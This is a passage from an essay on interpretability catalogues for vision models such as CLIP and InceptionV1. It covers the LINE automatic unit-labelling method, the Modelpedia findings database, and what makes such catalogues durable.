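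ImageNet is also a questionable source of examples for CLIP's units, because it has few images of politicians, fictional characters or written words. The top photographs for the Spider-Man unit may mostly show spiders. A reader who wants to check the 2021 findings will probably need to find more suitable images.

Bocini's browser has a separate address for every unit, as Microscope did. The thesis also tests whether more than selectivity should count when people judge a unit. Bocini scored ten units on four measures and averaged them:

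- **Selectivity** is how well the unit's activation separates images of its supposed subject from other images.
- **Causal impact** is how far CLIP's output vector moves when a program sets the unit to zero or doubles its activation.
- **Robustness** is how stable the activation remains when a program adds noise or makes small adversarial changes.
- **Human consistency** is how often people recognize the subject in images that activate the unit strongly, including synthetic ones.

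All ten units scored close to 1 for selectivity, so that measure couldn't distinguish them. The average of the four measures varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The average of the first three also predicted human recognition better than selectivity alone.

Bocini chose the ten units because they were highly selective, so it isn't surprising that their selectivity hardly differed. Ten units are also too few to establish what predicts human recognition. But causal impact would be a useful addition to a catalogue page, since a program can measure it without human participants.

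### Catalogues of directions and classes

The dashboards that Stevens and colleagues made let a reader start from a photograph instead of a unit number. The reader highlights part of the photograph, and the program finds the directions most active there and shows other images that activate them strongly. One direction in CLIP, for instance, responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal.

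That direction is called CLIP-24K/20652. The name gives the model, the approximate number of directions in the autoencoder, and the direction's number. It doesn't give the layer or the training run, so two autoencoders of the same size could have different directions with the same name. Retraining an autoencoder can change its directions even if the vision model stays the same.

Some releases leave most of the work to the user. For example, lewington's *CLIP-ViT-L-scope* is a sparse autoencoder release for a larger CLIP model, but one of its example folders has picture grids for only three directions.

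LENS is better for finding out how a model recognizes a particular class. Its page for "espresso" includes concepts such as black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. LENS's makers call the handle a bias, and it plays a similar role to the noodles that helped InceptionV1 recognize a wok. Clicking on a concept's synthetic image shows crops of photographs that activate the concept.

A concept's importance score is its share of the total class logit, summed over all images that the model assigns to the class. Suppose three images have espresso logits of 8, 10 and 12, and the handle contributes 2, 3 and 4 of these. Its importance is then 9 / 30 = 30%. This score doesn't show whether the handle helps distinguish espresso from other classes, because the handle might add just as much to the logit for "cup". The 2019 comparison atlases suit that question better because they plot the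 difference between two classes.

### Letting a program name the units

Readers of a picture catalogue usually have to name the units themselves. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming with a language model and an image generator. It needs a unit's activations, but not the network's weights or gradients.

1. The program runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It puts the five best class names on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and scores them again using generated images.
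2. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label. If "strawberry" and "cherry" have done well, it might propose "red fruit".
3. The image generator makes five pictures of the proposed label, with different angles and lighting.
4. The program records the unit's average activation on these pictures as the label's score, and adds the label to the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader label based on the best three. The program scores this too, then returns the label with the highest score.

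For one unit, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The program eventually found "weightlifting", which scored higher. The broader label, "table-based exercise", scored worse.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on late layers of six networks, using 100 units from each. On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of the units and was an ImageNet class name for the rest. Automatic labelling with a fixed vocabulary would miss those new labels.

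They used two tests to compare LINE with other methods. The first generates pictures of a label and measures how often one of them activates the unit more strongly than a control image does. The second uses a separate image-and-text model to estimate how well each image in a dataset fits the label, then correlates this with the unit's activation:

| Method | First test, six networks | Correlation, six networks | Correlation, four ResNets |
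|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

LINE has an advantage in the first test because it uses the same image generator as the test. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the other methods' scores.

The second test is less favourable to LINE than Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest. They conclude that its labels fit the whole range of a unit's activations, but a correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation. The low correlation is partly unavoidable, since most images in a dataset have nothing to do with a given label. LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect also disappears on the four ResNets. The other two networks are vision transformers, on which a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect.

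The researchers also had an image editor remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding units' activation almost to zero. This is better evidence for those labels than either score, although the photographs are only examples. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added visible errors, so a failed test didn't necessarily mean the label was wrong.

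LINE's main weakness is that it looks for the label with the highest average activation. If a unit responds to violins at a strength of 9 and foxes at 8, the search may concentrate on musical instruments and never try foxes. The starting labels also affect what LINE finds. It failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, which the researchers attribute partly to a scoreboard that began with unrelated class names.

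Labelling a whole network would also take a lot of computation. With five pictures for each of eleven new labels, LINE would generate 55 pictures per unit, or about 320,000 for all of InceptionV1. Image generation accounts for 88% of LINE's running time, so Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend a smaller generator or fewer rounds for large jobs.

### Recording findings instead of pictures

They also suggest collecting labels like these in a catalogue that several of their colleagues at Warsaw's Centre for Credible AI helped to build. Bernat, Płudowski and colleagues (2026), in *Modelpedia*, catalogue published findings about models. Each finding is a database record with links to the model, dataset, method, general concept and source. It can also link to related work. This is one of the records:

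| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FX-003 |
| Finding | An explanation method links the caption word "doll" to an image patch with the printed word "dollar" |
| Model | CLIP, variant not specified |
| Method | weighted Banzhaf interaction index |
| Concepts | shortcut, feature interaction |
| Type of evidence | observational |
| Key metric | none |
| Caveat | a single example, with no test that removes the printed word |

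The caveat is especially useful because readers can see from it which experiment is missing. The record also doesn't specify which model in the CLIP family was used, so someone who wanted to repeat this test wouldn't know which one to choose. A Microscope link would have identified the model.

Modelpedia classifies evidence as observational if researchers describe a pattern they saw, correlational if they compare measurements without changing the model, and interventional if they change something inside it. A page of top photographs for 4c:447 would probably count as observational, while setting its weights from the wheel detector to zero would be interventional. Most of Modelpedia's findings rest on correlational evidence.

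To fill the catalogue, a program searched the abstracts and reviews of papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and selected 972 papers by keyword. A language model then extracted 1,026 findings, which it had to support with quotations. It found none in about 45% of the selected papers.

A second language model checked the records against the papers and confirmed all 1,026 findings, although it noted small discrepancies in the key metric for about 20% of them. It may have been too lenient, since it rejected none. Bernat and colleagues don't assess whether the papers themselves are right.

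The catalogue doesn't yet help much with the older vision models. The program has searched only two years of one conference, so it hasn't covered the Distill articles on InceptionV1 and CLIP. It also accepts only findings about models that existed before the study, so Cammarata's results for the networks he trained himself wouldn't qualify even if he had published them at ICLR.

### What would make a catalogue last

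A lasting catalogue needs identifiers that still work after its website goes offline. A unit's identifier needs to specify the exact copy of the network, the layer and the unit number. Modelpedia's developers plan to store a hash of each paper, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. A hash of the network's weights would similarly show whether two catalogues depict the same copy of InceptionV1.

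It also needs data that other people can download and host. Three of the seven catalogues in the table above are on Hugging Face, so a change there could affect all three. Neuronpedia, the counterpart for language models, has made its source code public so that others can run their own versions. Its developers paused most major changes for about two months to prepare for this. The site also holds data from many groups, including Alibaba and OpenAI, according to its list of releases.

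Copying a vision catalogue is harder because ImageNet's licence covers the photographs. But a catalogue could instead store each photograph's ImageNet number and the unit's activation on it, and anyone with ImageNet could restore the pages. For all 2,560 units in the CLIP dataset, with 100 photographs each, that would be 256,000 short rows. The file would be only a few megabytes, so a university archive, a journal and Hugging Face could each keep a copy.
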